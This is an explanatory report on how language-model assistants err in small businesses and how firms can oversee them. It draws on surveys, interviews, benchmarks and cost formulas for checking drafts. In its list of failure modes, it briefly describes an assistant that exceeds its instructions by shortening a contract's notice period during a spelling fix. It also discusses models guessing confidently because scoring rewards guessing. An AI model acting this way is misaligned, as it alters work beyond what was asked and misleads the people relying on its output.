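# How language-model assistants fail in non-technical firms, and what the evidence says about human oversight

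## How office assistants work and how they go wrong

Language-model assistants are software that writes text, answers questions and carries out office tasks on request. Shops, dental practices, letting agencies and bookkeepers use them to draft letters, reply to customers, summarise contracts and enter invoices. Each assistant is built on a language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and produces an answer word by word. Most answers are correct, but some are wrong despite being fluent, and somebody in the firm has to notice. Researchers who study human oversight look at how often people notice these errors and which working arrangements help them do so.

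In this report, an assistant is a language model that drafts text or answers questions when someone asks it to, such as a chat tool or the customer-service bot on a website. An agent is a language model with tools and permissions that let it send, buy, book or delete things by itself.

### The firm and its tool

A non-technical firm is a firm or department where nobody's job is to build or test software. In a small firm, responsibility for the assistant usually falls to an existing manager who may also oversee risk and compliance, according to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. CSET advises such firms to start with a cloud service and build nothing in-house. These services are easy to buy. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* offers the company's strongest public model on five subscription tiers, and recommends a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, for most everyday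 work. Staff have often been using private accounts for some time before the manager chooses a service.

The manager seldom has a test set, a few dozen typical questions with known right answers, to try the tool on before relying on it and again after every change. CSET recommends that firms run their own tests under realistic conditions to verify the provider's claims. Firms need to keep testing after the purchase because the product keeps changing. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* that even small changes to the model, the search index or the help articles can cause new errors. LinkedIn has engineers to catch these errors, but a firm with no test set learns of them from customers.

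### How an assistant produces an answer

To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for fragments of words), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. The probabilities come from training in two stages. In pretraining, the developer fits the model to a huge collection of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts it towards answers that people or automatic graders score highly. Neither stage gives the model a table of facts to look things up in, so unless the product adds a search step, the model generates a refund policy the same way it generates any other text.

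Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why this process yields confident falsehoods. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Their analysis compares writing true statements with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and false, and shows that a model which would sort badly must also write falsehoods:

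error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, which is small after pretraining. Any person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. No pattern in the training text separates a stranger's true birthday from a false one, so the sorting error can approach one half, which brings the bound on the error rate close to 100%. As a special case, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

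Like a person's birthday, a small firm's cancellation terms can't be derived from a rule, and they appear rarely or never in the training text. That text does contain many other firms' terms, so the model can learn how such policies are worded but not what this firm's terms are. It may then produce a well-worded policy that the firm has never had, such as the fare rule that Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer.

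Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead of saying "I don't know" because of the way developers score them. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores 0. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. A guess with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so "I don't know" becomes the better choice.

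Researchers disagree about how far fabrication can fall. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that every language model will fabricate on some inputs. It also cites evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, which pulls post-training away from accuracy. The proof is less worrying for an office than it sounds, because it covers all possible inputs and an office asks a narrow range of questions. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. The SHS paper also cites findings that larger models' confidence tracks their accuracy fairly well on multiple-choice questions, so it seems possible to use that confidence to decide when a model should answer "I don't know".

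### Connecting the firm's own documents

Many products let a firm upload its price list, handbook and terms. When someone asks a question, a search component finds passages that seem to match and adds them to the model's input, and the model generates its answer from that input. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) credits it with supplying knowledge that was not in the training text and showing the supporting documents, so that a reader can check the answer against them.

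Retrieval reduces unsupported claims but does not eliminate them. Wang and colleagues tested several versions of LinkedIn's support assistant on 100 past customer conversations. With retrieval alone, 4.8% to 6.2% of answers contained at least one claim that the retrieved articles did not support. A heavily engineered version that strictly limited what the model could draw on brought this below 0.1%. Another language model graded the answers, and in a separate check such grading matched human labels 87% of the time. That is not accurate enough to confirm a rate as low as 0.1%, so the large drop is more believable than the exact final figure. LinkedIn is also a large company, and it ran the test on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the 5% rate is not an estimate of what a shop would see from an assistant it subscribes to today.

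Other gaps have nothing to do with the model's quality:

- An answer can follow its source faithfully and still be wrong. If the shared folder holds last year's price list, the assistant quotes last year's prices, and LinkedIn's test would have counted that answer as fully supported. Wang and colleagues call the "set-and-forget" assistant brittle for this reason. Their own system retires old articles and repeats its improvement cycle about once a week.
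- The folder may not contain the answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search comes back with nothing useful, a model that has learned to guess still has the same incentive to guess.
- Search does not repair arithmetic.
- The reader sees no seam between a sentence from the handbook and one from nowhere. As *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes it, an unsupported date or figure looks just like the text around it.

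### Three degrees of delegation

A firm can hand over more or less of a task to an assistant. At the least, the assistant drafts text for a person, who reads it and decides whether to use it. With more control, it answers outsiders directly, as a website chatbot does, and the customer has the answer before anyone in the firm has seen it. With the most control, it takes actions such as sending orders, changing bookings and paying bills. A wrong draft takes a few minutes to correct if the reader spots the error. A wrong answer to a customer may bind the firm or drive the customer away, and a wrong action may be impossible to undo.

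The lowest degree can become a higher one without anybody deciding that it should. People read a paragraph they asked for, but when they ask for changes throughout a forty-page file, they tend to look at the changes and trust the rest. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional domains. After 20 rounds of edits, the strongest models of that spring had damaged 25% of the documents' content on average, through errors that were few but severe and silent. Many of the documents, such as crystallography files and music notation, were unlike office documents, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Even so, rereading only the edited passage would miss this kind of damage in any file.

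### What goes wrong

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) uses "failure mode" to mean a recurring pattern of breakdown, in the technology or among the people around it, that leads to harm or the risk of harm. Eight failure modes are worth distinguishing in an office.

- Fabrication is a plausible statement by the tool that no source supports. Many writers call it hallucination. A letting agent asks for a letter about a late deposit, and the draft cites a regulation that does not exist.
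- A wrong figure is a number that the tool miscopies or miscalculates although the source is right. An invoice for £1,480 enters the ledger as £1,840.
- Context misfit is output that reads well but does not suit the firm's place, rules, language or customers. A landlord in Scotland receives a notice to quit that follows English law.
- Generic advice would be true of almost any business and so helps none in particular. A café owner asks why Tuesday takings have fallen and learns that she should post more on social media.
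- Sometimes the tool exceeds its instructions or forgets them. The office manager asks it to correct the spelling in a contract, and it shortens the notice period as well.
- Confidential data can leave the firm. A receptionist pastes a patient's letter into a private chat account to get a summary. By default Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, and other providers have their own terms, which somebody at the practice would have to read.
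- Review is missing when nobody checks the output before use. A newsletter goes to two thousand customers with last year's sale dates.
- Review in name only means that a person signs off without a check that could have found the error. A supervisor approves forty replies in five minutes because the procedure asks for an approval.

Context misfit limits what better models can achieve alone. Kalai and colleagues exclude errors that nobody could judge from the question and answer alone. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Only the user knew which kind was meant. In an office, the manager often knows the missing fact, so the person who can spot the misfit has to know the business, however skilled they are with the tool.

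Overreliance is accepting the tool's output when it is wrong and a reasonable check would have shown the error. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice, or to miss what it did not flag. A bookkeeper who approves the £1,840 invoice without checking it against the original on her desk has over-relied on the tool. If she looks only at the entries the software highlights in red, automation bias is a likely reason. An escaped error is one that passes review and reaches a customer, client, court or account.

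People already expect some of these failures. Li and colleagues showed 960 people in the United States short scenarios drawn from real incidents. Many were aware of failures visible in the output, such as fabrication, but participants were often unaware of failures that began earlier, in how developers had gathered data or released the product. The participants were members of the public, and the survey did not ask about office routines. Still, failures in the survey were hard to recognise when they could not be seen in the output, and missing review and leaked data cannot be seen there either.

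### Forms of oversight

Human review means that a person checks a particular output before anyone uses it. Oversight is broader and includes every arrangement by which people keep control: review, sampling, permission limits, escalation and later audit. All of these take time, so it matters what the break-even error cost is, meaning the cost at which a single missed error would cancel out the time the tool saves.

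With sampling, a person checks some outputs, for example five invoices in every twenty, and lets the rest through. The aim is to learn how well the tool works, and most errors will go uncaught.

Permission limits apply before an assistant produces any output, and they don't depend on anyone paying attention. CSET recommends giving a system access only to the data it needs and restricting what it can do. For example, a firm might let an agent prepare payments that only the owner can release, or grant refunds of up to £50.

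Escalation means passing a case from the tool to a person with the authority to settle it. Wang and colleagues describe a LinkedIn system that falls back to human support when its automated parts fail. Without that authority, a trainee can only repeat what the chatbot said, and the customer has a second conversation without getting a decision.

Later audit checks outputs after they have taken effect. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an example from a university course, not a business, in which an automated examiner questioned 247 students about their own programs and recorded grades without prior human review. Students could appeal to teaching assistants, who read the transcript and the code. Students filed 23 appeals across 461 graded results, and 13 of those appeals arose from one recurring error, which staff then corrected for every affected student. A reviewer reading one transcript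 at a time might have taken that error for an isolated slip. But appeals find only the errors that somebody has a reason to report, so they miss errors in a person's favor, such as too high a grade or too large a refund.

### How reliable the tools are now

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can complete whole freelance projects. It uses 240 projects, each with the client's brief, the input files and the version that a professional delivered. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the professional's, and the majority of three judgments decided. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable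 files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%; some had more than one of these faults. Many failures occurred because agents could not check and correct their own work.

Thirteen months later, scores were much higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* records scores of 4.17%, 8.3% and 15.8% for successive Claude models. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, scored 21.3%, so a firm that follows this recommendation uses a model with about half the top score.

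The 59% figure can't be read as the share of letters an assistant gets wrong, because the index leans towards design, video, architecture and data work, leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client, and asks for a professional's standard. Its evaluators also had an advantage that offices lack, as they spent 11.4 minutes on average on each judgment, with a finished professional version beside the agent's.

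*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to short, simple tasks. It contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and across the variants, the same five averaged 86%, and the weakest of the 18 scored far lower. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is relevant to firms that give their assistants photographs of receipts. The researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in an earlier trial, so the exam overstates how often models fail on ordinary requests, and the gap between single-try and consistent accuracy is more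 useful than the error rates themselves.

The gap between an assistant's accuracy on each invoice and its accuracy on a whole batch grows with the size of the batch. If an assistant reads each invoice correctly 98% of the time, and one mistake doesn't change the chance of another, the chance that a batch of 20 is entirely right is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about one batch in three contains an error. At 99% accuracy per invoice, the chance of an entirely correct batch is 82%, and at 96% it is 44%. To get 95% of batches entirely right, the assistant would need about 99.7% accuracy on each invoice.

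Errors are often not independent. More than half the appeals in *Explain Your Code* had a single cause, and an unusual invoice layout from one supplier could likewise cause many of the errors in a ledger. Suppose 1,000 invoices are split into 50 batches of 20, and 20 invoices are wrong. If the errors are independent, about 17 batches will contain at least one. If they share a cause and all fall in the same batch, every invoice in that batch will be wrong and the other 49 batches will have no errors. Somebody who checks five invoices in each batch will be certain to catch the bad batch, but will have only a one in four chance of finding a lone error in a batch. A manager cannot tell from the provider's accuracy figure which of these situations to expect.

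It also doesn't show how large an error will be. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same statistical task 20 times and ran every script it wrote on 7,700 datasets. Three scripts did not run. Eight did about as well as the mid-ranked human experts in an earlier competition, and five gave wildly wrong estimates, two of them off by more than 100 billion standard deviations. The causes were subtle, such as ignoring an instruction about the form of the data. A bookkeeper would notice an invoice for a hundred billion pounds but could more easily miss the £360 error in the ledger, which comes from the same kind of process.

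Codex 5.2 is no longer a current model, and neither are the models behind the LinkedIn and document-editing figures. Error rates date quickly. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. An older model's error rate records what that model did and, at most, hints at which kinds of task are hard. Findings about how people check may last longer, because a new release does not change the reader's eyesight, workload or trust in fluent writing. A 2023 experiment can still inform a manager about the share of errors that reviewers catch, even though its count of errors per hundred answers describes a product that is no longer sold. But checking may also change as errors become rarer. Someone who encounters an error in every tenth reply may read differently from someone who encounters one in every five hundredth, and most firms are moving from the first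 situation towards the second.

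## What surveys and interviews say about use and checking

To check an assistant's output, someone has to know that an assistant produced it, and managers often don't. Surveys of American firms and Danish workers show roughly how many people use these tools and whether their employers arranged it, but they cover much less about who reads the output before it goes out. The best source on that is a set of interviews with small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria.

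### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys about 1.2 million businesses. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from about 117,000 of them to AI questions covering November 2025 to January 2026. They found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%).

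Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms. The most common use of generative AI was writing or editing (85%), followed by searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Two thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it. So the typical American user is writing or editing text and can read it before sending it.

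Only about one firm in ten responded. The survey is mainly about general business conditions, so there is no strong reason to think AI enthusiasts were more likely to answer, but very busy firms may be missing. In the survey, "AI" covers more than language models. Comparisons with earlier years are risky because in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). An office that drafts its letters with a chat tool might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

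Growth since then has come from larger firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that overall use stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. According to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees used AI, and the figure in retail was around 14%.

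JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) uses payment records instead of survey answers, covering 4.6 million small firms that bank with Chase. In 2025, 12% of them paid for a generative AI service, up from 6% in 2024 and under 4% in 2023. Firms that first bought AI in 2024 typically started at about $20 a month, roughly the price of one person's subscription. These figures understate use because they leave out free tools, AI features inside other software, and anything an employee pays for privately. The omissions include the use that a manager is least likely to have approved.

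### Use that the firm did not arrange

Bonney and colleagues note that workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not adopted it. By their figures, workers used AI in 23% of firms but only 18% of firms had adopted it, so this happened in at least 5% of firms. Even this minimum includes only use that the person filling in the form knew about.

That person probably misses a lot of AI use. In the Census figures, firms with at least one worker using AI account for 41% of jobs. A separate survey of individuals, which TechInformed sets beside those figures, found that about 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. If both figures were exact and covered the same workplaces, every employee of those firms would have to be a user. Differences in the surveys' coverage and wording may explain some of the mismatch, but an owner could also easily be unaware that a receptionist uses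 AI.

The most reliable figure for chatbot use that employers did not arrange comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They worked in 11 occupations well suited to chatbots, including accountants, office clerks and customer support staff. Among those whose employers neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided a chatbot or training, about 41% had used a chatbot at work at least once, and 7% used one daily.

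Many workers who used chatbots without their employer arranging it were breaking no rule. In an earlier version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), only 6% of workers said their employer prohibited chatbots. Another 13% said there was no policy, and 18% didn't know whether there was one. Smaller firms were more likely to have no policy, while larger firms were more likely to have their own chatbot. So in a small firm, use that the employer hasn't arranged will usually mean a personal account that no rule covers. Bans seem to have some effect, since use under a ban was about a third of the baseline rate, but workers who keep using chatbots despite a ban have a reason to hide it.

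A rule such as "a second person reads every AI draft" covers only the drafts that people declare. A supervisor who thinks a trainee wrote a letter will look for a trainee's mistakes, such as clumsy wording or a missing attachment, and may not check whether the regulation it cites exists. Sampling has the same problem. If a firm checks five of every twenty assistant-written replies, it can choose only from the replies it knows about, which leaves out those written with a private account.

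Checking the output doesn't protect confidential data that someone has already typed in. When an employee uses a private account, the firm has no contract with the provider, so it can't set how long the provider keeps the text, limit which files the tool can reach, or look up what the employee pasted. Employees who leave the firm also keep their chat history. Some people set their own limits. In an interview, the sales lead at a Kenyan importer described letting ChatGPT draft emails but never giving it the monthly sales figures. It is hard to find out how many people are less careful, since a survey would depend on respondents admitting it.

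### What small businesses do before they send a draft

That sales lead was one of 27 people interviewed for *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026). They came from 21 businesses, each with fewer than 250 employees, including a law firm, a printer, a real-estate business and an outdoor-recreation company. Twelve owned or had founded their firms, and 21 dealt with clients. The interviews took place between July and October 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release.

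Making a draft fit to send was usually harder than writing it. A financial consultant said that work that used to take two hours now took thirty or forty minutes. Abdulhamid and colleagues call the effort of making a draft fit to send "release work". It begins when a document is about to leave the firm and someone outside could challenge it. It may involve several people, but in a small business one person often does all of it.

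The most thorough checks were at the law firm. A partner told staff to treat an AI answer as a starting point and then go back to the statutes and parliamentary reports. A librarian checked with the official Gazette and the government printers to see whether Parliament had changed the legislation. This is a good arrangement because the librarian's sources are independent of the model, so a fluent draft can't influence them.

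Other checks were weaker. One consultant gave the same prompt to three tools and compared the answers. Agreement between tools is some evidence that an answer is right, but models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake, and when the tools disagree the user still has to choose an answer. The head of business development at the law firm asked about the Meru people's account of creation, objected to the answer, and got a second version and then a third. Nothing on the screen showed which to believe.

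Participants also had to find missing sources themselves. The importer's sales lead got an answer that seemed right, but the tool's links led to error pages, so the sales lead had to search for references to defend it. Assistants connected to a search engine probably produce fewer dead links today. But finding the source last is risky, because someone who already has the answer will look for pages that agree with it and may stop at the first one.

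Some users did not give certain tasks to AI. A research lead at the printing firm let it help with financial analysis but not make financial decisions. The head of a creative-writing business used Google for facts instead. A firm can set similar limits through software permissions, but nothing enforces these personal rules. They depend on each person remembering them, and a new employee may not know about them.

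Much of the repair involved output that did not fit the local context, and it depended on local knowledge. The law firm's partner complained of "really Americanised" answers that missed a scanned Kenyan case which changed the interpretation of a statute. The head of the outdoor-recreation company gave up on a tool that could pronounce "London" and "Everest" but mispronounced local names. A reviewer who knew the law in general, but not Kenyan law, could have approved the answer that missed the case.

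Some of the editing served purposes other than checking. One founder reworded drafts so thoroughly that readers would struggle to tell AI had written them, and a trainer in the power sector added material to manuals to claim them as original work. Edits like these take time and feel like review, but they can leave a wrong figure in place. They also remove the stock phrasing that might have prompted the next reader to check more carefully.

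The researchers recruited only people who had used a generative AI tool at least three times a week for six months, which excluded anyone who had tried one and given up early. Seven of the 27 participants came from the same law firm, which supplied the best example of organised checking, and three of the businesses were technology companies. The interviewers worked for Microsoft Research Africa, part of a company that sells such tools. Participants may also have described more careful habits than they keep when busy. Some showed how they used the tools, but the researchers did not measure how many errors their checks caught. The study is good evidence that these checks exist and that people find them necessary, but it does not show how common they are.

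Nobody seems to have published a comparable recent study of who checks the output in small firms in Europe or North America. *Context Collapse* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) is the closest. It draws on interviews with 15 professionals in the United States and Canada, including an accountant, a pharmacist, a legal manager and an event organiser. The tools did not account for the circumstances of these people's work, and they had to put in extra effort to get usable results. The Kenyan and Nigerian accounts describe the same kind of problem. But the researchers chose experts who use AI often, and they did not set out to study small firms.

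The Danish survey suggests that checking becomes part of some people's jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers to describe any new tasks that chatbots had brought. About 8% of users had such tasks where the employer had taken no initiative on chatbots, compared with roughly 17% where it had. Of the new tasks related to AI, 35% were quality review or ethics and compliance. That category is loose, since it includes teachers trying to detect homework written by AI.

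### Using the tool where nobody can check it

One case from the Kenyan and Nigerian interviews is an exception to the pattern of people tidying up drafts on subjects they know. A partner in a contracting and supplies business used AI while helping to write a joint proposal in a field where the partner admitted having no deep experience or understanding. The partner was pleased with the result and thought AI had made it possible to contribute far more than many people with experience in the field. The power-sector trainer warned against this use, saying that outside your own field "you cannot review it, you cannot check".

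Both could be right. The proposal may have been excellent, but Abdulhamid and colleagues say that the interview alone can't show whether it was. The partner couldn't tell either, because a fluent proposal with a serious technical mistake would have looked just as good to someone new to the field.

An owner who knows contract law doesn't need much help with a contract, so a small firm saves the most, at least on paper, when the assistant does the work of a specialist the firm can't afford. But review by the firm's own staff is least useful in those cases. The firm can pay an outside specialist to read the draft, which uses up some of the saving, or it can use the assistant only for subjects that somebody on the staff understands, as the trainer advised.

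### Polished work that helps nobody

When the sender doesn't do the release work, the recipient may have to. In September 2025, BetterUp Labs and Stanford University's Social Media Lab named the result "workslop". Fortune (2025) quotes a definition of it as material made with AI that passes for good work but "lacks the substance to meaningfully advance a given task". A typical example is a market summary so general that it could apply to any café in the country.

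The researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States online in August and September 2025. According to The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside*, 41% had received workslop in the preceding month, and each incident took an average of one hour and 56 minutes to sort out. One of the researchers says in RNZ's *What is workslop?* that 53% of recipients admitted to making it themselves, and thinks the true figure is higher.

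The 41% is hard to interpret because of how the question was worded. Collins's *Is there an AI workslop problem?* quotes the question, which asked whether respondents had received content "that you believe is AI-generated" that looked as if it completed a task but was in fact "unhelpful, low quality, and/or seems like the sender didn't put in enough effort". A yes can mean that the content was useless, or only that the sender seemed lazy. It also depends on a guess about how a colleague wrote something, and people who dislike a memo may be quicker to blame AI for it. The question doesn't measure how often people write bad memos unaided, so it can't show whether AI has made office writing worse.

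Collins also doubts how carefully people answered. One respondent in ten said that receiving workslop made them see the sender as more creative, capable and intelligent, even though they had just called the work unhelpful.

BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee and more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures match if the $186 applies only to the 41% of employees who received workslop, which gives about $9.2 million a year, or $76 a month averaged over all staff. If it applied to every employee, the total would be about $22 million. Both figures are based on respondents' own estimates of their time and salaries, and BetterUp sells coaching that it presents as a remedy.

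The survey still points to a gap in how firms measure the benefit of an assistant. Someone who spends ten minutes producing a report with little substance has saved time, and will say so if asked. The loss falls on the person who receives it, who may not use the tool at all. In Denmark, about 4% of people who had never used a chatbot at work said that chatbots had created new workloads for them. In a three-person firm, there may be no colleague to fix the report, and the client may be the first to notice its problems.

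### Time saved and errors nobody noticed

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed workers about the time chatbots saved them. Users whose employers encouraged the tools reported saving an average of 3.6% of their working hours, and other users reported 2.2%, or about 86 and 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. The savings varied widely between occupations.

| Occupation | Hours saved, employer encourages use | Hours saved, employer does not |
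|---|---|---|
| Marketing professionals | 6.8% | 4.6% |
| Customer service staff | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Legal professionals | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| Office clerks | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Accountants and auditors | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| All 11 occupations | 3.6% | 2.2% |

The researchers built these figures from how often people used a chatbot and how much time they said it saved on a day of use:

share of hours saved = (share saved on a day of use) × (share of days used) + covariance

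The sum includes a covariance because people who use a chatbot more often also tend to save more on each day they use it. With encouragement, the sum is 0.070 × 0.369 + 0.010, or about 0.036. Without it, the sum is 0.057 × 0.227 + 0.009, or about 0.022. Most of the difference arises because encouraged workers used the tool on 37% of working days and the others on 23%.

A manager who starts encouraging the tool may not gain half an hour per person each week. Employers weren't randomly assigned to encourage chatbots, and some may have done so because their staff already found them useful. The comparisons held up when the researchers allowed for firm characteristics and the detailed mix of tasks, so the direction of the result is fairly believable, but its size is less certain.

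The reported hours are also less precise than the decimals suggest. Respondents chose a band, and the researchers counted anything from 15 to 60 minutes a day as 37.5 minutes. People may also overestimate their savings. A clerk may remember that a draft appeared in seconds but not subtract the quarter of an hour spent correcting it. Humlum and Vestergaard cite research on Microsoft's Copilot suggesting that users overstate their savings, and they say their own figures could be an upper bound for that reason. They found no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in tax and payroll records. This doesn't confirm the reported savings, but it doesn't disprove them either, since most users said they spent the time on other work.

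Errors are even harder to measure by survey, because people can report only the ones they noticed. Suppose two bookkeepers use the same assistant and it makes 20 errors for each of them. One reads quickly and finds 2, and the other reads closely and finds 15. In a survey, the close reader would report far more trouble with the tool, although she missed only 5 errors and the quick reader missed 18. A firm that reports few errors may have a good assistant or a person who checks its work poorly. To tell which, someone has to know how many errors there were, for instance by planting some in advance.

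## How much checking is worth its cost

Checking a draft takes time, and so does clearing up after an error that nobody caught. A firm that knows how often its assistant's drafts are wrong can weigh these against each other to work out how many minutes to spend checking each draft. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives formulas for this, adapted from the search theory that Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. Suppose a firm uses an assistant to draft the 200 quotations it sends each month, and 5% of the drafts contain an error, such as a wrong unit price or delivery date.

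### Time saved and errors let through

A stopwatch can't show whether a tool saves time, Lijo argues, because the quickest way to finish is to skip the checking. The comparison has to cover two complete ways of working, with the tool and without it, and count the errors in what each one sends out:

time saved = 1 − (average time with the tool ÷ average time without it)

extra escaped errors = (share of work sent out with an error, with the tool) − (the same share without it)

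Whoever counts the errors shouldn't know which pieces the tool helped with. The second figure can be negative, since a tool may also catch people's mistakes.

A tool that saves time and lets through no more errors is worth having. If it saves time but lets through more, the answer depends on what an error costs:

break-even error cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task

Suppose a clerk needs 20 minutes to write a quotation by hand, and 1% of her quotations go out wrong. With the assistant, she spends 2 minutes describing the job and sends the draft unread. She saves 18 minutes per quotation, but 5% now go out wrong, an increase of 4 percentage points. The firm breaks even if a wrong quotation takes 18 ÷ 0.04 = 450 minutes, or seven and a half hours, to put right. If it takes longer, the firm would do better to go back to writing quotations by hand. The break-even point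 can be much lower. Lijo calculates about 48 minutes for an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities.

### How long to check a draft

The clerk could also read the drafts before sending them. In Lijo's formulas the best checking time depends on four numbers:

- q is the share of drafts that contain an error, here 5%.
- κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, here 5 minutes.
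- R is the time it takes to repair an error once someone has found it, here 10 minutes.
- c is the time an escaped error costs later on, here 600 minutes, or ten hours.

The chance of finding an error in V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ). Five minutes of checking finds 63% of the errors, ten minutes finds 86% and fifteen finds 95%, so each minute achieves less than the one before. An extra minute finds about 1/κ of the errors that are left, a fifth in this case, and each one it finds saves c − R minutes. Checking therefore pays until the share of drafts with an unfound error has fallen to

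q† = κ/(c − R) = 5/590 ≈ 0.85%

If the drafts are wrong less often than that to begin with, checking doesn't pay at all. Otherwise the best checking time is

V = κ ln(q/q†) = 5 × ln(5.9) ≈ 8.9 minutes

A check of that length finds 83% of the errors, so about 1.7 of the ten wrong quotations each month escape. The firm spends 30 hours on checking, an hour and a half on repairs and 17 hours on the errors that escape, or about 48 hours in all. Without checking, all ten errors would escape and the firm would spend 100 hours on them. The clerk now takes 11.3 minutes over a quotation, including the 2 minutes of instructions. She is still much faster than when she worked by hand, and slightly fewer of her quotations go out wrong.

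### Why a better assistant may not mean fewer errors

It would be natural to expect fewer wrong quotations after switching to a more accurate assistant. The formulas give a different answer.

| Drafts with an error | Best check per quotation | Errors that escape each month | Errors that would escape unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 1.7 | 20 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 1.7 | 10 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 1.7 | 4 |
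| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.5% | none | 1.0 | 1 |

A sensible checker stops when the remaining risk of error falls to 0.85%, whatever it was at the start. If the drafts improve, she reaches that point sooner, so the firm saves time but its customers receive as many wrong quotations as before. Customers benefit only once the assistant's own error rate falls below 0.85%. At that point she doesn't check at all, and every further improvement reduces the number of wrong quotations they receive.

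To send out fewer errors before that point, the firm has to change one of the other numbers, and κ is usually the easiest to change. Suppose the assistant prints the price-list entry beside each figure, which halves the time it takes to find an error to 2.5 minutes. Then q† falls to 0.42%, the best checking time falls to 6.2 minutes, and only 0.8 errors escape each month. Counting the time lost to escaped errors, the firm saves about 17 hours a month, even though the drafts are no better.

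### Trusting the assistant too much

This assumes that the manager knows the error rate. Suppose she believes that only 0.5% of drafts are wrong, perhaps because no customer has complained lately. That is below 0.85%, so by her figures checking is a waste of time, and she stops. All ten wrong quotations now go out each month. The firm saves 31 hours of checking and repairs, which is visible in the timesheets, but spends 83 more hours clearing up errors, and that work may fall to somebody else weeks later. The net loss is 52 hours a month, or about 15.6 minutes per quotation.

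Lijo gives a general formula. If someone believes the error rate is m times lower than it is, but still checks a little, the loss per task is

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

If the belief leads her to stop checking altogether, as it does here, q/q† replaces m, and 5 × (5.9 − 1 − ln 5.9) gives the 15.6 minutes.

A manager who thought half the drafts were wrong, ten times the true rate, would have staff check each one for 20 minutes. She would waste about 23 hours a month, less than half of what the trusting manager loses. But her wasted hours would appear in the timesheets, so she would be more likely than the trusting manager to hear about them.

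### What it takes to drop review

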